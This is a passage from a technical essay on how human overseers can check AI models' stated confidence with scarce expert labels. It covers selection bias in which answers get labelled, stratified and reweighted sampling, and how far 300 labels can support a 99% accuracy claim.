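Training a model to state its confidence does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues found that a reasoning model trained with RLCR, whose reward combines correctness with a Brier score, was overconfident by 23 points on a set of hard mathematics problems and by 52 points on open-ended factual questions, but underconfident on an easier mathematics set. Fine-tuning the model on suitable confidence statements before reinforcement learning reduced its overconfidence on the hard problems to 12 points, but still left an expected calibration error of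 31% on the factual questions.

Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in their life-expectancy questions. When the prediction had to be within one year of the truth, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. They also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 1 roughly means that confidence does not respond to difficulty. The average was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is encouraging, but the margin in each question made its difficulty obvious, which is not the case when a legal argument contains a subtle flaw.

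Even among questions of the same kind, the answers that someone can check are rarely a random sample. At a given confidence c, the accuracy of the labelled answers is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c, \text{labelled}) = P(\text{correct} \mid c)\,\frac{P(\text{labelled} \mid c, \text{correct})}{P(\text{labelled} \mid c)}$$

The fraction equals 1 only if right and wrong answers with the same confidence are equally likely to get a label. Right answers often have clearer arguments and are easier to check, which pushes the fraction above 1.

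*Theoria* (2026) provides a rare measurement of this effect. Its system certifies an answer if it can express the reasoning as a series of acceptable steps. It certified 105 of 185 answers and declined the other 80. Graders then judged all 185 against the known solutions and found that 92.4% of the certified answers and 72.5% of the declined ones were right. The system had certified 63% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones.

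An overseer who had verdicts only on the 105 certified answers would see that 97 were right. The other 80 answers could all be wrong or all be right, so the accuracy on all 185 could be anywhere from 52% to 96%. The actual accuracy was 84%. Collecting more labels on certifiable answers would not narrow that range.

Research mathematics has similar filters. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used AI to screen attempts at 700 conjectures before human experts judged them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the team classified 13 problems as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. The experts' verdicts provide little information about the attempts that the screening rejected. *Bolzano* (2026) describes making 3,800 automated attempts and then sending a few hundred solutions to the researchers whose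 papers had posed the problems. Their replies provide labels, but researchers may be more likely to reply when a solution is easy to follow.

Filtering by the model's own confidence can also distort results. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) used GPT-5-nano to classify sentences from the US central bank and estimated how the bank's stance changed with inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086, and the model's labels gave 0.048. Keeping only the sentences with a confidence above 90, which was meant to improve the estimate, lowered the slope further, to 0.026.

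### Choosing which answers to label

Suppose an overseer wants to know the error rate among 10,000 answers. The model gives 9,000 of them a confidence of 0.98 and the rest 0.60, and both confidences match the actual accuracy, so the true error rate is 5.8%. Labelling 600 randomly chosen answers would estimate this rate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The table shows how many labels two other methods need for the same precision.

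| Method | Labels with high confidence | Labels with low confidence | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 540 | about 60 | 600 | none |
| Stratified in proportion to group size | 411 | 46 | 457 | 24% |
| More labels where errors are likely, with reweighting | 242 | 94 | 336 | 44% |

Stratified sampling fixes the number of labels from each confidence group, so a sample can't contain too many easy or hard answers by chance. The better confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the more this reduces the number of labels needed. In the earlier example with three confidence groups, the reduction would be 20%.

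Many models' scores do not separate correct answers from wrong ones that well. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models as graders of students' science answers. Of the confidence scores stated by the models or derived from token probabilities, 86% were above 0.8, and the scores ranked correct grades only slightly above wrong ones. Stratifying by such scores would save very few labels.

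The method in the last row is a simple form of active selection, which concentrates labels where they are most informative. With fixed numbers per group, the estimate is most precise when an answer's chance of being labelled is proportional to √(c(1 − c)). The labelled set then contains too many errors. In the example, about 12.6% of the 336 labelled answers would be wrong, more than twice the true rate. Reweighting corrects this by dividing each error by the probability π that the answer would be labelled:

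$$\hat e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{1-y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where N is the number of answers and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An error in the high-confidence group counts as about 37 errors, and one in the low-confidence group as about 11. If the model's confidence is wrong, the estimate stays unbiased but the saving shrinks or disappears.

Every answer must have some chance of being labelled. Many active learning methods label only the answers the model is least sure about, and weighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being labelled. Weights are also needed if calibration sets contain extra errors, as Ma and colleagues suggest, because a map fitted to such a set without them would make the model underconfident.

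Unell and colleagues propose a different way to choose which answers people rate when measuring how well a judge model's scores correlate with human ones. Their method draws 20 random subsets of the answers and measures the judge's agreement with other models on each. People then rate the subset on which that agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Averaged over 15 sets of human ratings, the method needed 32.5% fewer annotations than random selection to reach the same error. On one medical dataset it needed 25 annotations instead of 50, which would save about $1,040 at five minutes per annotation and $500 an hour.

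In individual trials, however, the method beat random selection only 54% of the time, and its advantage shrank with more annotations. It also loses the guarantee of an unbiased estimate. Unell and colleagues measured correlation rather than calibration, so the saving may not carry over to checking a model's confidence.

### A budget of 600 expert judgments

Consider an overseer who can pay for 600 judgments on a model's answers to specialist questions. At 109 minutes each, they would take 1,090 hours. The cost would be about $51,000 at the average wage behind the GDPval estimate, or $545,000 at the oncologists' rate. The overseer wants to leave answers unreviewed if their confidence is at least 99%. One reasonable division is:

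| Purpose | Judgments | How to choose the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training a predictor | 240 | More from risky answers, some from every confidence level |
| Recalibration | 60 | At random from all answers |
| Checking | 300 | At random from answers with a corrected confidence of at least 99% |

The training share is the most doubtful, because the EliCal experiments used at least 1,000 labelled questions. The overseer should first train on self-consistency, then use the 240 judgments to find topics on which the model is consistently wrong. If self-consistency already ranks the answers well, some of the 240 would be better used for checking.

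Sixty labels are enough to fit a temperature or a Platt curve, but they provide almost no direct evidence about the highest confidence levels. If a fifth of all answers have a corrected confidence of 99%, only about 12 of the 60 labeled answers come from that group, and most likely none of the 12 is wrong. The 99% figure then depends mainly on the shape of the curve.

Recalibration may also leave no answers with a score of 99%. When Wang and colleagues recalibrated models' social science measurements on 1,000 labels per dataset, three of the four maps tended to move all the scores close to the average accuracy. The ECE often fell below 0.03, but the scores no longer separated good measurements from bad ones. An overseer who gets this result has no group of answers that can safely skip review, and should spend the remaining labels on improving how the scores rank answers.

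Suppose enough answers remain at 99%. The overseer freezes the predictor and the map, draws 300 answers from this group and sends them to experts. For each error count in the table, the last column gives the chance of finding that many errors or fewer if the group is exactly 99% accurate.

| Errors among 300 | Accuracy the overseer can claim with 95% confidence | Chance if true accuracy is 99% |
|---|---|---|
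| 0 | at least 99.0% | 5% |
| 1 | at least 98.4% | 20% |
| 3 | at least 97.4% | 65% |
| 6 | at least 96.1% | 97% |

The overseer could claim that at least 99% of these answers are right only if the 300 labels showed no errors, which would happen just one time in 20 even if the group were perfectly calibrated. With three errors, the expected number, the overseer could say that the result is consistent with 99% and that accuracy is probably at least 97.4%. Using all 600 judgments for checking would help only a little, because the expected six errors would support a claim of about 98%. Reliably telling 99% from 98% would take about 1,550 labels. A judge model could make the 300 labels as informative as about 600 at most, unless its error rate was lower than that of the answers it was judging.

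The claim would apply to the group's average, not to any single answer or topic. If a topic made up 0.3% of the group and the model got every answer on it wrong, there would still be a 41% chance that none of the 300 labeled answers was on that topic. The claim would also apply only to answers from the same source and period as the sample, and would not extend to harder questions that get the same score.

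The experts' own errors matter at this level too. If they rejected 2% of correct answers, a group of 300 correct answers would appear to contain about six errors. A second expert could easily recheck those six, but finding any wrong answers that the first expert accepted would mean reviewing the other 294 again. On questions like those in HealthBench, the overseer could at most claim that a randomly chosen physician would approve a certain share of the answers.

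Finally, the experts may be unable to judge some answers. Suppose they find no errors in 270 of the 300 but cannot reach a verdict on the other 30. Dropping the 30 would suggest an accuracy of at least 98.9%, but hard-to-check answers may be wrong more often, as were those that Theoria declined. If the overseer counts all 30 as wrong to allow for this, they can claim only that at least 87% of the answers given at 99% confidence are right.
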